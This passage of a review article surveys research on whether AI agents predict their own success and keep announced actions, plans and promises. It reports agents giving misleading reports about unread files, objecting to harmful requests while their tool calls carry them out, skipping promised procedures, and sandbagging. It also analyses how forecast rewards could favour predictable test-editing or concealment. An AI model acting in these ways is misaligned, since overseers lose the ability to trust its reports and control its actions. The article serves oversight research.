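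Not every model found such faults reliably. After a bug search, GPT's confidence dropped by 11 points on working repairs and 12 points on failed ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast would have had about the same effect. Gemini's confidence dropped by 5 points on working repairs and 18 on failed ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The larger drops on failed repairs suggest that these two models were finding real faults, although with so few tasks the difference could be chance. The bug search also cost more than twice as much, at $0.52 a repair against $0.23.

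A second opinion from another company's model would not have solved the problem. Before the work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task was more likely to succeed or fail, but only 13% of those shared verdicts were right. In a comparison on 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's repairs higher, so the reviewers were not simply favouring their own work. GPT gave its own repairs a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's repairs 91% and its own 72%.

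### Acting on the forecast

An overconfident agent does more damage if it acts on its forecasts. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this with money in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, after first measuring models' forecasts on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate on these tasks, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success. The researchers turned off the models' written reasoning because a model that reasons first could solve the whole task before giving its forecast.

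Each model then received offers of nine coding jobs in a row. For each job, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and the model learned the result before the next offer. On average, the model could do half the jobs. Accepting or declining every job would therefore earn an average of $0, while a perfect forecaster would average $4.50.

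GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate as it saw more results, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the jobs by the fifth offer. Its profit rose because being pickier let it benefit from the ranking of jobs it already had. That ranking had not improved, and its forecasts were still too high. No model's average forecast fell to 50%, however many failures it had seen. People in Epley and Dunning's studies made similarly poor use of base rates.

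Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated forecasts. They grouped the decisions by how much the model had won or lost so far, and looked in each group for a forecast threshold above which the model accepted and below which it declined. The best thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions.

The thresholds also indicate how much a model dislikes losing. A contractor who cares only about average profit should accept any job with a chance of success above 50%. If a model that has won nothing so far accepts only jobs above 80%, it is indifferent at exactly 80%. A four-in-five chance of gaining a dollar then balances a one-in-five chance of losing one, so a lost dollar counts four times as much as a gained one. Repeating this calculation at each level of winnings gives a utility function, a scale of how much the model values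 each total. All the models had utility functions that rose with money, and all were averse to risk.

The evidence for rationality is weaker than it appears. Any threshold between 0% and 100% makes the calculated function rise with money, so that check could not have failed. A model that accepts almost every job will also fit some low threshold almost perfectly. And the models gave their forecast just before their decision, in the same reply, so they may have chosen the decision to match the forecast. It is safer to conclude only that a model's stated forecast predicted well which jobs it would take on, but poorly which jobs would succeed.

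The experiment can't show whether any model knew its own particular strengths, because the researchers drew the jobs from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A forecaster who knew only which tasks are hard for language models in general could have earned the full $4.50.

Overconfidence can even help an overseer detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test, for example to hide a dangerous skill. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions on a 100-question test but predicts that it can answer all of them. If it gets 50 wrong on purpose to score 50, it will answer only about 30 of the other 50 correctly, for a score of about 30. Barkan and colleagues expect that current models would miss their target by enough for testers to notice.

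Their last experiment used 499 longer repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro. Ten models could each make up to 70 tool calls per task, and gave a new forecast after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models at first got better at ranking the tasks they would solve above those they would fail, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve. Their ranking later became worse than it was at the start, as their confidence slowly caught up on the tasks they would fail. Models that reasoned in writing did no better than the others.

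This seems to contradict the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues saw. The difference may come from who made the forecast. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned a separate agent that was reading an unfinished attempt and was told to look for signs of confusion. This explanation is only a guess, because the models and tasks also differed. In both experiments, more information about the attempt often did not help agents distinguish future successes from failures.

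### Training on outcomes

These models had no special training in forecasting their success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to do so. The agent attempted each household task six times in ALFWorld, a text simulation. With each action, it stated the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. After each attempt, the agent received a reward for every forecast it had made, equal to 1 minus that forecast's Brier score.

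This reward favours honesty, because an agent earns the most on average by stating the true chance. If that chance is 20%, an agent that states 20% earns 0.84 on average, and one that states 50% earns 0.75.

Hathidara tried four variants of the reward. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent solved about as many tasks as before. Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success was rare, as the average stated confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Discrimination improved less, with the AUROC measured over the first three steps of each attempt rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

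It is harder to say what the agent had learned, because an AUROC that pools different tasks can make forecasts look better than they are within any one task. Suppose an agent attempts an easy job and a hard job ten times each. It succeeds nine times on the easy job and once on the hard one, and it forecasts 90% for every easy attempt and 10% for every hard one. The 20 attempts contain 100 pairs of a success and a failure. The forecasts rank 81 pairs correctly, tie on 18 and get one wrong, so the AUROC is 0.90, counting each tie as half. Among attempts at the same job, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. These forecasts would help someone decide which job to give the agent, but not which of ten attempts at the same job to stop.

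Hathidara therefore also compared attempts at the same task. The AUROC for these comparisons was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after, with no reliable gain in any variant. However, only 15 to 20 tasks had both successes and failures to compare. The agent had mainly learned to recognise sooner which tasks it would fail. In one check before training, when the agent gave its single most likely reply, its forecast at the first step was exactly 50% for all 64 tasks. After training, its first forecasts ranked the tasks somewhat better than chance.

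A second problem arises when an agent repeats its forecast as it works and all the steps are scored together, because failed attempts can run longer than successful ones. Suppose every successful attempt ends after five steps and every failed one runs to a limit of 50. A rule that simply lowers its score at each step would reach an AUROC of 0.95 across all steps, because most steps in failed attempts come later than any step in a successful one. But the rule gives every attempt the same score at the third step, so it can't distinguish those that will succeed from those that will fail. Something similar happened in ALFWorld, where about 20% of attempts succeeded but contained only 6% of the steps, which implies that they were about a quarter as long as failed ones. Counting steps matched or beat the stated confidence of every trained agent over whole attempts, but did no better than chance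 over the first three steps.

A high AUROC for an agent's running confidence means little unless the researchers compared attempts at the same step. Otherwise, the confidence may only reflect how long each attempt has run, which an overseer can measure without a language model.

In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training improved the agent's ability to distinguish good from bad attempts at the same game by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three steps, but there was no gain over the whole game. The improvement may not transfer to other kinds of work, since the models that Yax and colleagues trained could track their own accuracy only on questions similar to the training data.

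A model seems to contain some information about success even when its stated confidence doesn't reflect it. Before training, the spread of the Qwen agent's word probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did in all three of Hathidara's test settings. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, found that the internal activity of three small open models working on programming and database tasks predicted success better than measures based on the models' output. Such methods require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its agent usually lacks.

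An agent may be doubtful because the task is hard or because the request is unclear, and a single confidence figure doesn't distinguish the two. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents state their confidence in the next action separately from their doubt about the request, and ask the user for details when that doubt was high. In a version of ALFWorld where half the tasks lacked necessary details, these agents scored 73% higher than agents prompted for one confidence figure on a combined measure of asking when needed and not asking otherwise. The distinction is useful to an overseer, who can fix an unclear request in a sentence.

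### Forecasts of what an action will cause

A repair that passes its test but also makes expired passwords valid again would count as a success in all of these experiments. An overseer worried about such side effects needs a forecast of what an action will cause. Developers have begun to build predictive guardrails, in which a model predicts the consequences of an action before the agent carries it out. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these predictions are good and whether agents use them. In the paper's main comparison, the same model acted and predicted the consequences.

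In a test of the predictions alone, seven models read the first part of a recorded run and predicted whether a particular action, from the current one up to five actions later, would break a safety rule. In the paper's example, an agent reads an internal report, drafts a public summary and then publishes a version containing private names. A good forecaster would predict the third action while the agent was still reading.

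Overall accuracy is misleading here. If 10 actions in 100 are risky, a forecaster that labels everything safe is 90% accurate but misses every risk. Zhao and colleagues also measured recall, the share of risky actions that the forecaster flags. For several models, recall dropped sharply when they forecast beyond the current action, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. The decline was not steady, and one model's recall held up comparatively well.

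Forecasting further ahead is harder partly because the forecaster has to guess both what the agent will do next and what will follow. The scoring is also strict about timing. If a forecaster expects the agent to publish the names at the third action but the agent does so at the fourth, the forecast counts as both a false alarm and a miss. That warning might still help an overseer, so the recall figures probably understate how useful the forecasts could be.

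Using the forecasts had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues scored four agents from 0 to 100 on how well they respected limits on tools, files and information in simulated office work. When the agents could consult a forecast but were free to ignore it, their scores changed by between −3.4 and +2.6 points. When a forecast of risk blocked an action until the agent revised it, all four scores rose, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points. But three of the four agents completed less of their work, and on average the agents used more than six times as much text per task as they did without forecasts. On simulated household tasks, blocking improved safety for one agent but not consistently for the others.

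Even safety gains from blocking actions don't prove that the forecasts were accurate. When the researchers reversed the forecasts for one agent, so that the guardrail blocked actions the model had forecast as safe and allowed those it had forecast as risky, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1. Task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7, because the agent could hardly do anything, which also left it few chances to break rules.

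Forecasts of no risk may themselves cause harm. In one recorded run, an agent that was about to publish something received a zero-risk forecast, took it as confirmation and published without further checks. Some agents without access to forecasts had thought of such dangers themselves. If a guardrail misses most distant risks, its zero-risk forecasts are least reliable for actions whose consequences arrive late.

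### Underestimating ability in general

The most recent models seem to make the opposite mistake about their general ability. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 5 December 2026) describes quick experiments in which models estimated their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, gave itself about the same score as Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. Letting the models search the web and run code to test themselves barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from models working out how recent their training data was and inferring that they must be a newer model.

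Variengien suggests that models learn what they are like from text about earlier AI systems rather than from their own performance, which would explain why their general estimates are low. When an agent considers a particular task, however, it can read the problem, see a plausible way to solve it and overlook what might go wrong, as people do in the planning fallacy. The agent doesn't consult a record of its past performance in either case.

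The two mistakes are also compatible because a high place on the index doesn't guarantee success at a given job. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). So a model could underrate its score on the index and still be too sure of finishing one of those tasks.

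Overconfidence on particular jobs may also be shrinking. The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and those Kaddour and colleagues tested date from around the start of 2026. If forecasts reflect what older systems could do, they may stay the same while ability grows. An agent that always forecasts a 75% chance of success would go from overconfident to underconfident as its success rate rose from 30% to 90%. The evidence is mixed. On the short Python tasks, overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but there was no such trend among Llama and GPT models.

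Newer agents still misjudge work they have already done, which is indirect evidence that their forecasts need checking too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Tosato (2026) found that 12 agents left files unread in 68% of file reviews and gave misleading final reports about this in 80% of those cases. An overseer who has learned to discount one model's forecasts should measure the accuracy of the next model's forecasts too, because the old correction could be too large or even in the wrong direction.

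## Do agents carry out the action they have just announced?

An announced action should be the easiest forecast for an agent to get right, because the agent only has to do what it has just said. Agents often weigh several options in writing before they settle on one, so it can be harder to tell which action an agent announced than whether it carried it out.

### Reading the announcement

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) compared language models' stated decisions with their moves in simulated games of Texas Hold'em poker, and the results depended on how the stated decision was identified. On each turn, a model reasoned in writing and then chose a move, such as folding (giving up the hand), calling (matching the current bet) or raising. A program searched the reasoning for phrases like "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one as the stated decision. By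 this method, the move contradicted the stated decision 26.4% of the time for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The models also wrote their decision on a separate line in a fixed format. When the program read that line instead, the mismatch was 0.7% for Haiku and 1.8% for Flash-Lite.

Most of the apparent contradictions were errors by the program that searched for phrases. For example, a model might write that it should raise, then add that calling would be best against a more cautious opponent. The program would record a call, so when the model raised, it would seem to have contradicted its announcement. The program also found no decision in about half of Haiku's replies and a quarter of Flash-Lite's.

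An overseer can avoid this error by making the agent state each action in a fixed format. But the low mismatch rates don't show how well an agent keeps an announcement it made ten steps ago, because the model stated its decision just before the move in the same reply and only had to repeat a single word. Some models also often leave out the decision line. DeepSeek-Reasoner's mismatch rate was 1.4%, but only 62% of its replies stated a decision that could be checked.

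The models' reasoning before a decision predicted the move less well than the announced decision did. Wang had the models write down their estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in as a share of the pot, a rule for combining the two, and a decision. The rule was to fold if the chance was below the price, raise if it was more than 0.05 above, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance at 0.42 and the price at 0.167. The rule required a raise, but Haiku announced a call because of the hand's "marginal strength", so a prediction based on the numbers would have been wrong.

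Misapplied rules accounted for a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors. Haiku's other classified errors came from bad estimates and close decisions. In 217 of the 218 misapplications, Haiku chose a more cautious move than its rule required. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut the share of decisions with this error from 13.9% to 6.8%. If a coding agent argues that the fault lies in a shared library and then announces an edit to a local file, the overseer should expect the local edit.

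### Kinds of mismatch

*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes mismatches between what agents announce and what they do, in order to compare the habits of different agents. Its instructions for a judge model distinguish four kinds of mismatch, which the coding agent can illustrate.

| Mismatch | What the agent announces | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | It will run the date tests | It searches the test files for a word and runs nothing |
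| Wrong parameters | It will edit the date-conversion file | It uses the editing tool on the test file |
| Omitted action | It will run all the tests before finishing | It finishes without running them |
| Unannounced action | It will edit the date-conversion file | It makes that edit and also deletes a folder |

The instructions also list exceptions. An agent hasn't omitted an action if it thinks further and takes it later in the same turn. An action doesn't count as unannounced if something earlier in the conversation explains it, such as a user's request to clear out old folders. A monitor that compared each announcement only with the next log entry would raise false alarms in both cases.

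Whether a model omits an action seems to depend heavily on whether it reasons first. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares models' judgements about whether a task requires a tool with whether they call one. On tasks that always required a tool, one version of the open model Qwen3-235B often recognised the need but made no call. This was more common than calling a tool without recognising the need, by 43 percentage points. The difference was 2 points in the version that reasons in writing before it acts. Judging that a tool is necessary isn't quite the same as announcing its use, but the result suggests that some omissions are failures to turn a correct judgement into a command.

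The model may not be at fault when the parameters are wrong. As *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) points out, a command passes through several layers of software between the model and the tool, and any of them can change it. An ordinary log doesn't record what each layer received. The coding agent could have asked for the right file, and a faulty layer could have substituted another. To rule this out, the overseer needs a record of the command as the model wrote it and another as the tool received it.

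### Refusing in words while acting

Taking an unannounced action is more serious when the agent says it is refusing to take it. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models plainly unethical workplace requests, such as deleting emails before a court could demand them. It used 108 scenarios and varied the language, the social pressure and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). The models had 21 ordinary office tools, none harmful in itself.

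The models made tool calls with real content in 16,822 cases. A judge model, reading the text and calls together, found that in 8.57% of these cases the model refused or objected while its call carried out the harm. Qwen3-14B, for example, tried to pay a bribe while objecting that bribery was illegal. The rate varied widely between models. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, gives these mismatches as a share of the 6,480 requests each model received.

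| Model | Cases with a substantive call | Share of those with a refusal or objection | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 272 | 50.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,603 | 37.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,246 | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97 | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | undefined | 0% |

Llama 4 Scout has the worst share because it made few substantive calls and half of those came with an objection. Overall, Llama 3.1 8B combined refusal with harm more than four times as often as Scout. Six models had a share of zero, but none of them made more than 79 substantive calls. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls, so their share is undefined.

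Not all of these cases are broken announcements. The judge read the model's final text, which may come after the call, so some models may have acted first and objected later. One of the researchers checked 83 Portuguese cases and agreed with the judge on 14 of the 21 it had put in this category, but also found some it had missed. Correcting the overall figure for both kinds of error gives 12.9%, with an uncertainty range of 4.9% to 24.1%. When Bonás and colleagues replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69% of those that came with a refusal or objection changed something, such as a file or a candidate's status, though an overseer who read only the text would have counted them as refusals.

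### Keeping to a plan

An agent that writes a plan announces several actions at once, usually before seeing the results of the early steps. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write plans for household, software and web tasks. They then gave each plan to an ordinary agent built on the same model, and the agent was free to depart from it. A run counted as following its plan only if the agent carried out every checkable step in the stated order, although it could take other actions in between.

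By this standard, agents kept to their plans in 12% to 45% of runs on the household tasks, the software tasks and one of the two sets of web tasks, depending on the model. On the other set of web tasks, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs. Agents kept to longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

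Some of that decline would occur even if the failure rate per step were constant. An agent that carries out each step 85% of the time, independently of the others, will complete 44% of its five-step plans and 20% of its ten-step plans. For two of the three models, the decline was faster than a constant failure rate would explain. This may be because longer plans go with harder tasks, or because the agents had a limited number of actions.

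The percentages depend on a scoring program that matched planned steps to actions. On 100 household runs, the program agreed only weakly with two human annotators, with kappa values of 0.31 and 0.34 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators agreed with each other hardly any better, at 0.35. If people can't agree on whether an agent followed its plan, an overseer can't expect software to determine it clearly.

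Oota and colleagues also enforced the plan with software that gave the agent its steps in the planned order. For one model, success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 92%. Extra attempts may explain part of the gain, because the best-performing version tried several plans and picked the most promising result. Enforcing the order also doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes. With a fixed plan and a limited number of actions, the agents completed every step in 54% to 73% of household tasks.

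Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied coding agents working for real developers. They could compare a stated plan with the log in 2,646 sessions. They sorted planned steps and logged actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and measured divergence as the share of planned steps that did not match the log in order. For example, if an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but runs the tests before the edit, only two of the three steps match in order, so the divergence is one third. The average divergence was 0.36, and agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average.

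This measure can err in either direction. An agent that planned to edit the date-conversion file but rewrote the test instead would be counted as having kept its plan, because both actions are edits. Some of the steps counted as abandoned were never part of a plan, because the language model that extracted planned steps from the agents' text also listed steps that were not there (33 of the 171 checked).

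How far an agent departed from its plan didn't predict whether developers later changed or removed its code. The odds ratio was 1.00, meaning no association, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 1.35. Agents have good reasons to depart from plans, because reading the code may show that a planned edit is unnecessary. Later corrections are a crude measure of quality, and an agent could misbehave without prompting one. But an overseer who investigated every abandoned step would spend most of their time reviewing ordinary work.

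### Promises that never vary

A standing promise covers situations the agent hasn't met yet. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, asked three open models how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave each model a workplace scenario with a list of options and challenged its choice. A judge model rated the strength of the initial promise from 1 to 5, and every model scored 4 or 5 in every run. After the challenge, GLM-5.3-Flash chose an option that broke the policy in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and Gemma 4 31B in 2.9%.

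These promises were right most of the time, but an overseer couldn't use them to predict which runs would fail. GLM would break its promise in about 62 of 1,000 runs, after promising just as firmly as in the other 938. The promises' average ratings were between 4.90 and 4.98, so there was almost no difference to rank runs by. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, the rate of broken promises is then just the rate of violations, and asking for the promise added no information.

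The promises didn't reflect changes in the agent either. Gemma complied in 97.1% of runs when it had a written persona and memories of resisting pressure, and in 91.2% without them, but it promised compliance equally strongly in both conditions. A question about the particular scenario might have produced more varied answers, but Kang and colleagues didn't test one.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) reports much worse results for agents' promises about how they will do a task. In the main experiment, models were told to check 50 files by opening them one at a time, but they also had a batch tool that processed many files at once. Under the default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions and used the batch tool in every one. None of the six models followed the procedure in any of the 60 default sessions.

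Compliance depended strongly on the task. Averaged over the models, it was 0% for opening files individually, 4% for masking personal details before an analysis and 97% for recording a reason for each decision. Removing the tool that processed files in bulk raised compliance from 0% to 75%. A single correction from the user fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it under the default prompt.

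The zeros should be read with caution. Shin gives the default prompt only as "check these files", so it is unclear how explicitly the models were told to open files one at a time in those sessions. When the prompt explicitly forbade reading files in bulk, Claude Sonnet 4 always complied. The models are also old, and most of the experiments used five to ten runs per condition. Still, the variation between tasks suggests that an overseer should check what shortcuts are available to an agent before relying on its promise to follow a procedure.

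### Promises that the agent can't keep

Some promises fail because the agent's software has no way to fulfil them. A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may not run again until the user writes to it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call such a promise an empty commitment. In *Empty Commitments*, they gave models 293 requests for later action, such as reminders, and varied which tools the models had.

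Four small open models, given no tools and no information about what they could do later, failed in 45.9% of their responses. Most failures were empty promises, and the rest were false claims to have already done the task. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, failed in 4.4% of its responses. It usually told the user plainly that it couldn't do what they asked.

The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-6.1 Sol judged the replies, including its own, and tended to flag responses that human annotators considered acceptable. After allowing for these false alarms, Tang and colleagues estimated that the small models failed at least 31.5% of the time. Failures were also more common on templates written for the study than on requests taken from real voice assistants, where the rate was 26.2%.

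These broken forecasts don't require bad intent, because a model can't know that it will be switched off between messages unless someone tells it. When the system prompt included this information, the small models' failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0%. The information didn't help when the models had a scheduling tool. They could then keep their promises, but they omitted the call that would set the reminder for 7.6% of the promises that needed one.

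A coding agent makes an empty commitment if it says it will check tomorrow's automatic build but has no way to start itself then. The overseer can detect this from the agent's list of tools, without waiting to see whether the check happens. Tang and colleagues relied on this in a monitor that checked each reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. The monitor reduced the failure rate by 42.5 percentage points when no tools were available, although rewriting a reply still doesn't schedule the promised check.

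### Does reliability fall with distance?

In the raw figures, agents follow through much less often on a plan than on their next action, partly because a single missed step breaks a plan. When agents stated their next move in a fixed format, they made a different move less than 2% of the time, while agents broke more than half of their plans in most of the tests by Oota and colleagues. If agents keep 45% of their five-step plans, and each step is equally likely to fail, the failure rate per step is about 15%. That is still well above 2%, but the comparison is weak because poker moves and household tasks are so different. The decline from shorter to longer plans is better evidence, because it comes from the same agents on the same set of tasks.

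Standing promises are an exception to the trend. They cover the longest period, yet the models Kang and colleagues tested broke them in only 3% to 6% of runs, while the models in Shin's default sessions never kept them. The difference probably has more to do with what each promise required than with how far ahead the models made it. In Kang's study the models had to pick a permitted option from a list, while in Shin's they had to do 50 small jobs when a single command seemed to achieve the same result.

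No study reviewed here measured all three kinds of commitment in the same agents. Researchers could have a coding agent state, in a fixed format, a general promise about tests, a plan for each repair, and each action before taking it. They could then score every statement against the same log. They would need to report failures per action, so that longer commitments did not look worse just because they contain more steps.

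Even if the trend is real, the most reliable announcements may be the least useful to an overseer. An announcement just before an action gives little warning, and the overseer's software could instead inspect the tool call before running it. A plan gives people more time to object, but the agent is more likely to depart from it.

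## Does a forecast change the behaviour it describes?

Asking an agent for a forecast may change what it does next. If the question makes the agent more careful, its forecast will look accurate, but the overseer will learn little from it about how the agent behaves on jobs where nobody asks for a forecast.

### Asking people

Asking people to predict their behaviour can change it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) describes a 1980 experiment in which S. J. Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Of these people, 49% said they would, and 31% agreed when they were later asked to do it. Only 4% agreed among people who had made no prediction. The forecast was 45 percentage points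 too high for people who hadn't been asked to predict, but only 18 points too high for those who had. Sherman called such errors self-erasing.

Greenwald and colleagues phoned 60 students on the evening before the 1984 US presidential election and asked 32 of them whether they expected to vote. All 32 said yes. The researchers couldn't confirm whether four of the students voted. Among the rest, 86.7% of those asked for a forecast voted, compared with 61.5% of the others. But Gerber, Orlich and Smith repeated the experiment with a larger group that was more representative of American voters and found no effect (*Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, 2003).

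*The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 tests with about 55,000 participants. On average, the questions shifted behaviour by 0.24 standard deviations. Small studies with large effects were suspiciously common, which suggests that researchers had not published disappointing results. Allowing for 18 missing studies lowered the estimate to 0.15. The effect was 0.38 in laboratories and 0.17 outside them. The effect was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for risky or undesirable behaviour, the category closest to an agent's misconduct.

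The true effect may be even smaller than 0.15. In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) objected that Wood and colleagues had included non-randomised studies. Their own review of randomised trials found an effect of 0.09 on health behaviour. The only preregistered trial in that review found no effect, and two later large trials on cancer screening and organ donation also found none.

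Researchers also disagree about why questions would change behaviour. One theory is that a forecast reminds people of the gap between their standards and their past conduct, and they act better to relieve the discomfort. Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2019), in *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors*, tried to increase that discomfort. Some of their 1,534 participants answered questions about six health habits, others first read a message urging them to live healthily, and a control group answered the same number of questions about shopping. Four weeks later, the people who had read the message reported healthier habits than the control group. Those who had only answered the health questions did not differ significantly from the control group, so the message may explain most of the difference.

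### Asking language models

The effect can be much larger in a language model, because its earlier answers remain in the text it reads before it acts. Asking can also make behaviour worse as well as better. The questionnaire from Kocielnik and colleagues was enough to make one Qwen model sycophantic, although the questions didn't mention a later task and the task didn't refer back to them.

Most studies of models' promises can't detect such an effect. Kang and colleagues, for example, asked for a promise at the start of every run, so they had no runs without one to compare. *Don't Ask* (2026), which examines models' numerical reports about themselves, notes that researchers who study people solve this problem by adding a condition that differs only in whether the measurement is taken. For the coding agent, an experimenter could ask for a forecast about the tests before half of the jobs and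 ask an equally long question about something else before the other half. A difference in how often the agent edited the tests would then be an effect of the forecast question.

### The forecaster controls the event

The theory of scoring forecasts assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. For example, a weather forecaster can't make it rain. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper that states the assumption outright. An agent that forecasts its own conduct violates this assumption, because it also decides what it does.

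Suppose a coding agent edits the tests with probability *p* and forecasts probability *q*. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, is (1 − *q*)² if it edits them and *q*² if it doesn't. The expected score is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is the penalty for misstating the probability, and an honest agent reduces it to zero. The second is the penalty for being unpredictable. A weather forecaster can't reduce the second term, but an agent can do so by behaving more predictably.

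| How often the agent edits the tests | Its forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0 |
| One job in ten | 10% | 0.09 |
| One job in ten | 0% | 0.10 |
| Half of all jobs | 50% | 0.25 |
| Nine jobs in ten | 90% | 0.09 |
| Always | 100% | 0 |

Rewarding an agent for accurate forecasts of its own actions partly rewards predictable behaviour, good or bad. An agent that always cheats and admits it gets a perfect score, while one that cheats on a tenth of its jobs and admits that does not. If training changes the agent gradually, whether it cheats more or less depends on how often it cheated at the start. An agent that cheats on 30% of jobs improves its score by cheating slightly less, while one that cheats on 70% improves it by cheating slightly more.

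The table also shows that the score does little to discourage a flattering forecast. The agent that cheats on one job in ten loses only 0.01 by claiming that it never cheats. It would gain 0.09 if it made that claim and then stopped cheating.

Developers can change these incentives, for example by adding a penalty for every job on which the agent edits the tests. A penalty of any size makes "never" the best policy overall, and a penalty of 1 or more also removes the incentive to move gradually towards "always". But the penalty applies only to edits that the overseer detects, so it gives the agent a reason to conceal them.

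The other way is to score the forecast against a measured rate instead of a single outcome. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this when it defines a score for a model's confidence in its answers. If the overseer runs the job 100 times and squares the difference between the forecast and the measured rate, the penalty for unpredictability falls to a hundredth of what it was. An agent that cheats half the time and admits it then receives an average penalty of 0.0025, almost as good a score as that of an agent that never cheats. The reward no longer pushes the agent toward or away from cheating, but the overseer has to run the job 100 times.

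It is an open question whether rewarding real agents for accurate forecasts makes them predictably bad at their tasks. The closest evidence comes from Hathidara's training, which rewarded an agent for accurately forecasting its success. The agent could have earned the full forecasting reward by failing every task and predicting failure, but it kept solving about as many tasks as before.

### When the forecast has an influence of its own

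An agent may also act differently because it has read its own forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. In its example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it judges likely to default, which makes default more likely.

They also analyse a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same mathematics applies to the coding agent. Suppose the agent leaves the tests alone on 70% of jobs when it forecasts a 50% chance of doing so, and each extra point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. The only honest forecast is 75%, because the true chance is then also 75%. Its expected Brier score is 0.1875. If the agent forecasts 83% instead, the true chance rises to about 77% and the score improves to 0.183, because exaggerating makes the agent's behaviour more predictable.

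Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this problem is general. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster without influence over the outcome always does best by being honest. They proved that for every such rule, there are situations where the only honest forecast doesn't get the best score. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. For events with two possible outcomes, they could design rules that keep the error as small as they like, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. They proved that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

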